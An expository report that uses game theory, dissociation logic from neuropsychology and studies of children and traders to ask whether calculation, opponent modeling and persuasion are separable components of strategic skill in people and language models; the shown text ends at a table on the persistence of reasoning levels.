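# Calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion as separable components of strategic skill

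## Three strategic abilities and what it would mean for them to be separate

Strategic skill is the ability to do well when the outcome also depends on other agents' choices, as in poker, auctions or coalition talks. It seems to draw on three abilities. Calculation means working out which move is best, given the rules and a belief about what the others will do. Opponent modeling means forming and updating an estimate of what another player knows, wants or will do. Persuasion means changing another agent's beliefs or choices by communicating with it. Researchers often test language models on one of these abilities at a time, but a model that negotiates a contract may need all three, so it matters whether they are separate.

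Suppose three towns, represented by Ana, Ben and Carla, have a joint grant of 90,000 euros to divide. Each has one vote, and two votes carry a proposal. Ana proposes first. If her proposal fails, Ben makes the second and last one, and if his fails too, the money goes back to the ministry. The three may talk beforehand, but nobody can enforce a promise.

Ana reasons backward from the last round, where Ben needs one vote besides his own. A town does better with 1,000 euros than with nothing, so Ben would offer 1,000 to either Ana or Carla and keep 89,000. Carla can therefore expect at most 1,000 if Ana's proposal fails. Ana can offer her 2,000, keep 88,000 and leave Ben with nothing. All of this is calculation, and it holds as long as everybody votes for the larger sum.

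Carla might vote down an offer of 2,000 euros out of indignation, or because Ben has privately told her he will give her half. Ana therefore has to estimate how likely Carla is to accept. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Carla would accept 2,000 and a 90 percent chance that she would accept 30,000, and expects to get nothing from Ben if her own offer fails. The low offer is then worth 0.3 × 88,000 = 26,400 euros to Ana on average, and the high one 0.9 × 60,000 = 54,000. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but including a model of Carla changes the answer.

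Now Ana privately points out to Carla that Ben, once he holds the last proposal, has no reason to keep his word. If this raises Carla's chance of accepting 2,000 to 80 percent, the low offer is worth 70,400, more than Ana could get from the high one even if Carla were certain to take it. Ana's expected payoff from an offer x is p(x) · (90,000 − x), where p(x) is the probability that Carla accepts. Ana calculates when she looks for the x that makes this product largest, models her opponent when she estimates p, and persuades when she changes p. Her argument to Carla also drew on a calculation about Ben and a guess about what Carla had been counting on, so it is hard to say where one ability ends and another begins.

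### The vocabulary of games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines game theory as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes with respect to those players' preferences, including outcomes that none of them intended. A player is anyone who makes choices in the game. A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a player, measured here in euros. A strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise in the game, so Ben's strategy includes what he would propose in the last round, even if the game ends before then.

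A belief here is a set of probabilities over what the other players will do. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, call it a conjecture, μ, and define a best response as any action a that maximizes the player's expected payoff u(a, μ) given that conjecture. Whether an action is a best response therefore depends on what the player believes, not on what the opponent actually does. If Carla would have taken 2,000 euros, Ana's offer of 30,000 was still a best response to what Ana believed, but it cost her 28,000 euros. Game theorists call this loss regret, meaning the difference between the player's payoff and the payoff from the best possible response. Ana's calculations were right, so her regret comes entirely from her estimate of Carla.

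In a Nash equilibrium, every player best-responds to a conjecture about the others, and all the conjectures are correct. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw each shape with probability one third. This strategy has an exploitability of zero, meaning that even a best-responding opponent gains nothing on average against it. But it also wins nothing on average against someone who always throws rock, even though the best response, paper, would win every round.

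Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The lecture slides in UBC's *Analyzing Games* use the example of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Games of pure coordination, in which everyone receives the same payoff, are the opposite extreme. The grant is a mixed-motive game, which falls between the two, because Ana and Carla both want some division to pass but disagree about the amounts. It also has hidden information, since Ana does not know what Ben promised Carla. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli deliberately use games without hidden information, in which everyone knows the rules and all the payoffs, so players can be unsure only about one another's choices.

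### Sally's marble

Psychologists study a broader ability related to opponent modeling, called theory of mind, which is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence behavior. Its classic test is a puppet play. In the version reported in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), 61 children watched a doll named Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. While she was away, a second doll, Anne, moved the marble to her own box. When Sally returned, the experimenter asked the children where Sally would look for it.

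A child passes by pointing to the basket, where Sally wrongly believes the marble is. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, check that the child followed the story. Every child answered both correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both, pointing each time to the marble's true location. Leslie (2000) later noted that a correct prediction must take account of Sally's desire for the marble as well as her belief about where it is.

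A child who passes the test has made a prediction but has no stake in it. Ana has to predict what Carla will do and then choose an offer that suits the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call predicting another agent's behavior literal theory of mind and adapting one's own play to it functional theory of mind. They argue that examiners assume a person who can do the first will also do the second, and that nobody should assume this of language models.

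### Four meanings of "separable"

Someone who calls two abilities separable may mean only that they can be defined separately. The formula for Ana's payoff defined her calculation this way, as taking a belief as input wherever the belief came from. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli likewise split strategic thinking into beliefs, evaluation and choice. Assessing this claim requires conceptual analysis, mostly from game theory, and no experiments. But separate definitions tell us little about real agents, because two things can be defined separately and still always change together, as the area and perimeter of a square do.

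By "separate", an engineer might mean that the abilities can be built as separate parts, such as a search program that picks moves and a language model that writes messages. One working program shows that this is possible, and its builder can measure how much each part contributes by removing it or replacing it with a worse one. But such a program is not evidence that a language model, trained as a single network, is divided in a similar way.

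The abilities can also be separate in performance, meaning that some agents are good at one and bad at another. The evidence for this is test scores from several agents, which require careful interpretation.

The most demanding meaning comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) defines two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can be changed without changing the other. Sternberg looks for selective influence, in which one factor changes part A but not part B, and a different factor changes B but not A. For a language model, the factors could be two kinds of further training, one in look-ahead and one in dialogue, or direct interference with the network's internal activity. In the training case, look-ahead training would have to change calculation but not persuasion, and dialogue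 training would have to change persuasion but not calculation.

Sternberg also distinguishes a pure measure, which reflects only one part, from a composite measure, such as winnings, to which several parts contribute. With a composite measure, the researcher also needs a rule for how the parts combine, and in Ana's case they are multiplied. Raising the probability that Carla accepts by ten percentage points is worth 8,800 euros at an offer of 2,000 euros and 6,000 euros at an offer of 30,000 euros. The value of persuasion therefore depends on the offer, even if Ana's persuading and calculating have no influence on each other. A researcher who looked only at winnings could easily take this as a sign that the two abilities influence each other.

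### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have for decades used separateness in performance to infer the parts of the mind, by studying patients who lost one ability and kept another. The same reasoning applies to test scores. The table shows invented results for three models.

| Model | Calculation test | Persuasion test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 20% |

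Model A's gap between 80 and 30 percent is a single dissociation. On its own, it is weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because the persuasion test may be harder and one general ability could produce both scores.

Model B's scores make that explanation much less likely. If both scores rose with a single ability, B's lower calculation score would mean that it has less of this ability than A, and its higher persuasion score would mean that it has more, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* presents this argument as a short proof, which it credits to Schmidt and Biafora. A pattern in which each agent beats the other on one test is called a double dissociation.

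In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010), drawing on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, requires that A do significantly better than B on one test and B do significantly better than A on the other. Comparing each agent's own scores across the two tests is not enough. A does better at calculation than at persuasion, and C does better at persuasion than at calculation, but A beats C on both tests, so a single ability that A has more of can explain the results. The differences must be significant because chance can produce large gaps on short tests. On tests of ten questions each, 80 against 40 percent is a difference of only four answers.

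The proof assumes that both scores rise with the ability. But models that calculate better may write stiffer, less convincing messages, so that persuasion falls as the ability grows. A single ability could then explain both A and B. Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that ruling this out requires two pairs of cases, one in which the scores move in opposite directions and one in which they move together. A and C are the second pair, since both scores rise from C to A. No single process can produce all three rows of the table if each score only ever rises, or only ever falls, with that process. If a score can do both, a single process could produce any pattern. Kadlec and van Rooij add that even when a single process is ruled out, the two processes behind the scores may depend on each other.

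The 1985 experiment contains a real crossover, though the paper did not present it as one. On a vocabulary test, the autistic children had an average mental age of five years and five months, against two years and eleven months for the children with Down's syndrome. On the question about Sally's belief, 20 percent of the autistic children passed, compared with 86 percent of the children with Down's syndrome. So general verbal ability does not explain who passes. The belief question might still have been harder for some other reason, and The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a relevant control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. In her story, Sally photographs the scene before the object moves, and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. The task is meant to be as hard as the original but requires no thought about anyone's mind.

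A single person who has one ability but lacks another can sometimes be enough to count against a theory that the first requires the second. Davies recounts how psychologists in the 1960s held that new long-term memories must pass through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted the theory because he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to memory. Patient KF did not fit it, because he could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Similarly, the claim that persuasion requires opponent modeling predicts that no agent will persuade well while modeling opponents badly, so an agent that clearly did so would be strong evidence against it.

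A double dissociation reveals less about internal structure than it may seem to. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but eats peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. An investigator who knew nothing of anatomy might conclude that people digest prawns and peanuts in separate systems. Similarly, two language models could share nearly all of their machinery for strategy but differ in a small component, such as a trained reluctance to pressure people, that sharply lowers one model's persuasion score. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks that have no separable components in any strong sense. Language models are networks of that general kind.

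Davies treats the whole method as inference to the best explanation, so its conclusions are not logically guaranteed. He also notes that neuropsychologists assume, among other things, that all healthy people share the same mental architecture, so that two patients are two damaged versions of one design. Models from different developers do not obviously meet that condition. A crossover between them is good evidence that the abilities can vary independently from one system to the next, but changing a single system and testing it again is a better way to learn how that system is structured.

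### The substitution test

Three of the main experiments on language models use what this report calls a substitution test, in which the researcher supplies one component of strategic play ready-made and measures how much play improves.

An experimenter can supply the model's belief about its opponent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tell the model how many steps of reasoning its opponent takes (game theorists call this the opponent's level, or level-k) and compare the model's choice with the exact best response. In one of their games, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If the description of the opponent implies a request of 20, the best response is 19, which pays 39. A model that asks for 18 gets 18, so its regret, the amount it loses by not choosing the best response,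 is 21. Because the model was given the belief, the error lies in working out what follows from it or in acting on it.

Researchers can also work out the best response for the model. Riemer and colleagues prompt a model to play a repeated game and, with a different prompt, to predict its opponent's next move. They then compute how well a perfectly rational player would have done by trusting those predictions. Suppose the opponent throws rock in all 100 rounds, and a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A model that mixes its throws evenly earns 0 per round on average. Throwing paper would have earned 1, so the model's regret is 1 per round. If the same model predicts rock correctly in 95 rounds, a player who chose the best response to each prediction would have a regret of between 0.05 and 0.10 per round, depending on which wrong shape the model predicted in the other five. The difference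 between the two regrets measures what the model lost by not using its own predictions.

The same logic applies to persuasion. An experimenter can give one persuader a full account of what its target knows and wants, have another find this out by asking, and compare the results. The second persuader needs what some researchers call planning theory of mind, the ability both to discover another agent's mental states and to plan how to change them.

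A substitution test locates the weak point of one agent in one game. If supplying a belief greatly improves play, the agent was bad at forming beliefs in that game. If it changes nothing, either the agent's own beliefs were already good enough or the problem comes later, in the calculation or the choice. The test doesn't show whether the agent has a separate internal part for the component the researcher replaced. A longer, more explicit prompt might also help for reasons unrelated to its content. One control is to supply a false belief. An agent that uses that belief will play the best response to the wrong opponent, and its losses will be predictable.

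## What game theory says each ability contributes

When two players have exactly opposed interests, a player doesn't need a model of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, a player who chooses each shape at random with equal probability averages 0 a round against anyone, even an opponent who knows this strategy.

The symmetry of rock-paper-scissors makes equal mixing easy to guess. If a win with rock instead earns 2 points and takes 2 from the loser, equal mixing no longer works, because an opponent who always threw rock would gain an average of a third of a point per round. The player has to find proportions that leave the opponent no profitable throw. The opponent's rock wins 2 from scissors and loses 1 to paper, so the player must throw paper twice as often as scissors. The opponent's paper wins 1 from rock and loses 1 to scissors, so the player must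 throw rock and scissors equally often. The player therefore throws paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the opponent's scissors also breaks even against this mixture. To calculate it, the player needs the opponent's possible moves and payoffs, which are in the rules, but no information about the particular opponent.

Every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has an equilibrium strategy of this kind. The average payoff it secures is the value of the game, which is 0 in both versions above. The assurance of averaging at least that much is the minimax guarantee, and a program that plays poker against a single opponent can rely on it.

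### What a model adds, and what it risks

A guaranteed 0 is a poor result against a weak opponent. Suppose someone throws rock 50 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 25 percent each. Equal mixing still averages 0. The best response is to always throw paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Knowing the opponent's habits is worth a quarter of a point a round, and those habits can't be worked out from the rules. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) write in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that equilibrium play in general guarantees at least the value of the game, but departing from it can often score much more. In the experiment by Riemer and colleagues, the language models that kept mixing evenly against an opponent who always threw rock missed this kind of gain.

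Always playing paper is risky because an opponent who notices, or who threw all that rock as bait, can switch to scissors and win every round. Its exploitability, the amount it loses relative to the value of the game against a best response, is therefore 1. If the player assigns probability q to meeting scissors every time, always-paper is worth 0.25 × (1 − q) − q on average, which is positive only if q is below 20 percent.

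Finding a good compromise between the two strategies takes calculation. A player willing to risk a third of a point a round could play the equal mixture two thirds of the time and paper the rest, which earns about 0.08 against the rock-lover. Throwing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third has the same worst case but earns about 0.17. Rock breaks even against this opponent, and it protects against scissors, which beat paper. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) credits McCracken and Bowling with the general idea of an ε-safe strategy, one whose worst case is within ε of the value of the game. Here ε is one third.

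The player also has to learn the opponent's habits from play, and a few rounds are weak evidence. Someone who plays each move with equal probability has about an 18 percent chance of throwing rock six or more times in 12 rounds, and so looking like the rock-lover. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, warn against relying on a single best guess about the opponent's strategy, because it will almost never be exactly right. They instead keep a probability distribution over many possible strategies and update it with new evidence.

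People's throws follow patterns that an opponent can find. Physics Today's *How to take advantage of a common rock-paper-scissors strategy* (2014) describes an experiment in which 360 students, in groups of six, were paired at random for 300 rounds. Winners tended to repeat their throw. Players who had lost at least twice in a row tended to switch to the throw that would have beaten their opponent's last one. Someone with these habits might throw each shape equally often overall and still be predictable from one round to the next. Programs can exploit patterns too. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes contests between bots in which the writer's best programs won 60 to 65 percent of their matches and the top programs won closer to 80 percent. A program that chose each shape at random with equal probability would be expected to win about as many matches as it lost.

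A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without giving up the equilibrium guarantee. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that this was impossible, then found algorithms that do it and published them in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). The algorithms depend on "gifts", which are mistakes that lose the opponent points even against a player following an equilibrium strategy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw earns 0 against equal mixing. But suppose players could also pass, which gives the other player a point. A player who mixes equally and sees the opponent pass is a point ahead of the guarantee, and can risk that point by playing paper with certainty for one round. If the opponent answers with scissors, the total is back to 0.

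A lucky win does not count as a gift. A player who risked every lucky win by playing paper would fall behind on average against an opponent who played scissors, because the lucky wins would no longer offset the unlucky losses.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the traditional standard of safety is too strict for large games, where computational limits leave even strategies that don't try to exploit an opponent somewhat exploitable. In games small enough to solve exactly, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the opponent's observed choices to propose a counter-strategy, then computes the best response to that counter-strategy in the full game before allowing its use. Because this calculation doesn't rely on the opponent model, it limits the losses if the model is wrong.

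### Where the guarantee fails

Ganzfried and Sun write that equilibrium has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games. Suppose Ana's and Ben's towns must each decide, without consulting, whether to build half of a bridge. A finished bridge is worth 10 to each town, and half a bridge is worth nothing. A town that repairs its own road instead gets 3 whatever the other town does. Both towns building is an equilibrium, and so is both repairing. If Ana plays her part in the better equilibrium while Ben plays his part in the worse one, her town gets nothing.

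Ana can still guarantee herself 3 by repairing the road. But building is better if she thinks Ben is more than 30 percent likely to build, because her expected payoff from building, 10 times that probability, is then more than 3. The rules do not give this probability, so she needs a model of Ben to estimate it.

A third player causes a different problem, because the other two can hurt a player who has calculated correctly. In the negotiation over the grant, Ana's backward reasoning gave her 88,000 euros, but Ben and Carla hold two of the three votes and can leave her with nothing if they join forces. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't hurt a player who sticks to it, because any change that hurt the player would benefit the opponent, and in equilibrium the opponent has no beneficial change to make. With three players, that protection disappears.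 If Carla turned down Ana's 2,000 euros by mistake, she could end up with 1,000 or nothing while Ben got most of the grant at Ana's expense. The same problem arises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and break alliances.

"Safe" has a different meaning when interests are mixed. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm designed to do well against several classes of opponent without giving any of them an incentive to hold its rewards at or below a "fair" value. The algorithm searches for the strategy that suits the opponent's class, and switches to one that enforces the fair value if it finds evidence of exploitation. Its safety therefore depends on monitoring the opponent, whereas a player who mixes equally in rock-paper-scissors is safe without doing so.

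### How many steps ahead?

If a good move depends on what others actually do, a player needs some theory of how they choose. Level-k reasoning is one such theory. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering anyone else, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* to make this reasoning easy to see. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. The obvious starting point is 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and each further step lowers the request by one.

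The chain never ends, because the best response to a request of 11 is to ask for 20 again, so no pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium, players randomize over the requests from 15 to 20 in proportions that make each request earn 20 shekels on average. A request of 17, for example, earns 17 shekels for certain and another 20 in the 15 percent of cases in which the other player asks for 18.

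Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table shows how much each request earns on average against these students. For example, a request for 17 earns 17 plus 30 percent of 20.

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium share | Students' share | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
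| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 14 or less | 6 or more | 0% | 13% | 14.2 at most |

A player who knew how these students choose would have asked for 17 and earned 23 shekels. Playing the equilibrium mixture would have earned about 20.3, the same as the students' average. Someone who reasoned five steps ahead and asked for 15 would have earned 16.2, less than someone who did not reason at all and asked for 20. A player does best by reasoning about one step further than the others, so the best depth depends on how far they reason. For this reason, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli object to treating either equilibrium play or deep reasoning as proof of strategic thinking in a language model.

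The belief can be imprecise. Arad and Rubinstein calculate that 18 is the best request for anyone who thinks more than 52.5 percent of the others will ask for 19.

Choices alone do not show why people stop where they do. A student who asks for 17 may have reached the limit of their calculation, or may believe that hardly anybody else reasons further. The students' written explanations help somewhat. Almost all who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning by steps, while those who asked for less often said they were guessing. Students who asked for 20 typically wanted the highest certain sum, so their choice was deliberate even though it looks like level 0. Arad and Rubinstein also tried one variant that made 20 a more prominent starting point and another meant to remove the cost of going lower, and neither led to deeper reasoning. But in a rival theory, the cognitive hierarchy model, each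 player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, and players at level 3 and above all ask for 17, so the depth inferred from a request depends on the theory. A substitution test can separate a limit on calculation from a belief about the other players by supplying the belief.

### Persuasion as a calculation about beliefs

So far, each player has taken the others' beliefs as given. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how far a speaker can change a listener's beliefs, even if the listener is perfectly rational and knows what the speaker wants. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must by law report the outcome honestly.

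Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does best with a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people test positive. A positive result therefore makes guilt exactly 50 percent likely, and the judge convicts all 60. She reasons correctly and knows how the prosecutor designed the test, yet half the people she convicts are innocent.

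The prosecutor can't do better, because a rational judge's belief after the test, averaged over the possible results, must equal her belief before it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since the judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, the share of convictions can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 percent.

To design the test, the prosecutor has to model the judge's starting belief and work out her best response to every belief she might end up with. He then calculates which spread of beliefs gives him the most convictions.

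Even a perfect calculation can fail if the prosecutor has the wrong model of the judge. Suppose the judge requires 60 percent certainty. The test designed for 50 percent then produces no convictions, although a test that was positive for 30 guilty and 20 innocent defendants would have produced 50. The opposite error does much less harm. If the prosecutor plans for 60 percent and the judge requires only 50, the prosecutor gets 50 convictions instead of 60.

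Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know how common guilt is. He sees only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors sought as many convictions as possible, half of the convicted were guilty and the rate of guilt is 20 percent. If they sought as many acquittals as possible, the rate is 70 percent. The cautious solution is to plan for 20 percent and use a test that is positive for all guilty defendants and a quarter of innocent ones, which secures a conviction rate of at least 40 percent. If the true rate of guilt were 30 percent, this test would convict 47.5 percent of defendants. A prosecutor who knew the rate could convict 60 percent, so the uninformed one would get 12.5 fewer convictions per hundred cases. The example also shows how modeling can depend on calculation, since the prosecutor infers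 what the judge knows by working out which beliefs would make her past decisions sensible.

All this assumes that the prosecutor must report honestly. In cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. Even a prosecutor who knew the truth would then call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him and convict nobody. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyze cheap talk between a better-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects both of them. They show that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

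Suppose a contractor knows the right budget for a job, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and wants to receive 10 more than that. If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would add 10 to every one, so only vaguer messages can be credible. The contractor can credibly say "small job" if the right budget is below 30 and "large job" if it is above 30. The client then pays the average of the range, which is 15 for a small job and 65 for a large one. A contractor whose right budget is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the contractor wanted 25 more instead of 10, no message would be credible in equilibrium. Informative talk requires reasonably close interests, and the persuader has to know how close the listener thinks their interests are.

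Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state that in zero-sum games, where interests are completely opposed, every cheap-talk equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as meaningless babbling, whereas players with identical interests can reveal everything. So in zero-sum games, where a player can safely ignore who the opponent is, talking to a rational opponent also gains nothing. Real persuasion usually falls between the prosecutor's binding test and cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from speakers who can withhold information but not lie to speakers who can lie freely.

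### Are the abilities inputs to one another?

The three abilities are arguably distinct functions, because they have separate definitions and fail in different ways. The student who asks for 15 reasons correctly from a mistaken belief about the others, as does the prosecutor whose judge is stricter than expected.

But these abilities depend on one another. The prosecutor's optimal test must account for the judge's starting belief and her best responses, so an error in modeling or calculation makes persuasion less effective. Level-k players predict their opponent's move by calculating it from the opponent's position, then calculate their own response. Only calculation can sometimes be used without the other two, as when a player finds the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors from the rules.

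The main objection is that an agent can play well, even optimally, without an explicit model of anyone, as Riemer and colleagues point out. In reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, "model-free" methods learn directly what to do, and they can express the same behavior as "model-based" methods, which first learn how their surroundings work. For example, a player facing the rock-lover could keep a running average of what each throw has earned. The averages will approach 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors, so the player will settle on paper without ever estimating how often the opponent throws rock.

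But the missing estimate can be worked out from those three averages, because only an opponent who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, would produce them. The two players behave differently once the payoffs change. Suppose a win with scissors now earns 4 points and the loser loses 4. Against the same opponent, scissors is worth 0.5 a round and paper −0.5. The player who knows the opponent's percentages can switch to scissors at once, while the one with the running averages will go on throwing paper until enough losses have lowered its average. Changing the payoffs but not the opponent therefore tests whether an agent has a model it can put to new uses.

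The same objection applies to persuasion. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained small language models to persuade other language models, rewarding the persuader when the listener moved toward the desired position. They treated the listener as part of the environment and did not train the persuader to predict it. A small model learned to persuade about as well as much larger ones, and what it learned carried over to other listeners. However, by their description, the prompt contained the listener's prior beliefs and payoffs, so the persuader learned by trial and error how to use this information but did not have to discover it.

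The theory therefore predicts that persuasion depends on the other two abilities. Better opponent modeling should improve persuasion when targets differ in what they believe or want, and better calculation should improve it when the persuader must choose among many possible messages. Training in persuasion need not improve either of the other abilities. One would expect to find good calculators who persuade badly, but few good persuaders who are bad at modeling their targets.

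This prediction is about near-optimal persuasion. A salesman with one standard pitch can do well without thinking about the customer, as long as most customers resemble those the pitch was made for. A fair test of the prediction would need to include targets with unusual beliefs.

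## Studies of people: reasoning scores, theory-of-mind scores and play

Psychologists developed theory-of-mind tests for people, so before anyone uses one to forecast how well a language model will play, the first question is whether it forecasts how well people play. This is the test's predictive validity, meaning how well its scores predict performance in the activity it is meant to stand for. The second question is whether theory-of-mind scores improve on a forecast based on reasoning ability alone, since clever people may do well at both the test and the game.

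### Children asking for tokens

Fe, Gill and Prowse tested 730 children aged five to twelve at five schools in Santander, Spain, for *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (working paper 2020, final version 2022). In the theory-of-mind test, the children heard short stories and answered questions about what a character believed or wanted, and then about what one character believed about another's beliefs. The reasoning test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the child picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. The researchers compared each score with those of other children the same age.

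The correlation between reasoning and theory-of-mind scores was 0.28, so differences in one account for about 8 percent of the differences in the other. This is close to the correlation of 0.24 between theory of mind and intelligence in a meta-analysis of 77 results that Fe and colleagues cite.

About eight weeks later, the children played a simpler version of the 11–20 game, with requests of one to six tokens and a bonus of ten for undercutting the other player by exactly one. They played five times against random children from their school and did not learn the results. Each number made up between 13 and 19 percent of requests. Against this mixture, the best request was 5, which earned 6.8 tokens on average, while a request for 6 earned 6.0.

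Theory of mind and reasoning both helped a little. With the other score and age held constant, a child one standard deviation above average in theory of mind was 1.7 percentage points more likely to ask for 5, from a base of 19 percent. The difference was 1.9 points for a standard deviation in Raven's score and 2.0 points for each extra year of age. The theory-of-mind effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, although a simpler comparison of children above and below the median for their age showed a clearer gap of five points. Multiplying the change in the likelihood of each of the six requests by what that request earned, then adding the results, gives a gain of about 0.06 tokens a game per standard deviation of theory of mind. That is roughly 1 percent of the 5.1 tokens the average child earned.

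The researchers also told some children whether their opponent had scored above or below average on the Raven's test. Among the older half of the sample, 28 percent asked for 4 against a high scorer and 19 percent against a low scorer. Asking for 4 is the best response to someone who asks for 5, so these children seem to have expected a stronger opponent to think one step further. The younger half's choices did not differ reliably with the opponent's score.

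Theory of mind mattered more in a second game. One child, the allocator, divided ten special tokens by choosing between two splits. The allocator could keep eight or five in one version and two or five in the other. The receiver could then hand one token back. An even split gave the receiver five tokens in both versions, but it was the generous choice in the first and gave the allocator the larger available share in the second. Among the 207 receivers who got an even split, each standard deviation of theory of mind widened the gap in giving between the two versions by 14 percentage points. The Raven's score widened it by 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

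Fe and colleagues conclude that the two tests draw on different mental processes, but the 13-point difference between the two numbers could be chance. The numbers have standard errors of 5 and 6 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 8. The game also measures whether children notice what the allocator gave up and want to reward it, rather than how well they play. A receiver who hands back a token ends up with less.

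The token game gives a hint of the reverse pattern. Children with higher Raven's scores were more likely to switch to asking for 5 from one round to the next (p = 0.053), while theory of mind made no detectable difference. Together, the two games suggest that reasoning and theory of mind contribute separately, but both effects are small and not clearly separate.

### Reading a market

If a trader with inside information keeps buying at rising prices, other traders can guess that the buyer knows something, provided they think about why anyone would place those orders. In *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) compared the brain activity of people watching markets with and without insiders. They hypothesized that people use theory of mind to read the markets with insiders. In support, they found that skill in predicting price changes in those markets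 correlated with scores on two theory-of-mind tests.

This correlation alone might only mean that able people do well at everything. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2018), in *What Makes a Good Trader?*, considered several abilities at once in laboratory markets and identified three that drive performance. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, helps traders with the statistics. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer, helps them extract information from orders by avoiding biases. Theory of mind helps them judge how informative an order is. These roles are close to the distinction between calculation and opponent modeling, though successful trading evidently needs both.

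### Does a deep reasoner stay deep?

If strategic skill were a stable trait, someone who reasons two steps ahead in one game would reason about as far ahead in the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, had 116 students at Ohio State University play four "undercutting" games and six guessing games, and estimated each student's level of reasoning in every game.

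In an undercutting game, a player usually wins 10 dollars from the other by picking the number just below the other's. In a guessing game, each player has a range of numbers and a target. For example, the first player chooses between 100 and 500 and earns more the closer the choice is to 0.7 times the second player's number. The second player chooses between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's number. A level-1 first player expects the second to choose 600, the midpoint of the second's range, and so picks 420. A level-2 first player expects the second to reason at level 1 and choose 390, and so picks 273.

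The table shows how often a student had the same level in two games, and how often that would happen if levels were drawn at random.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games against guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

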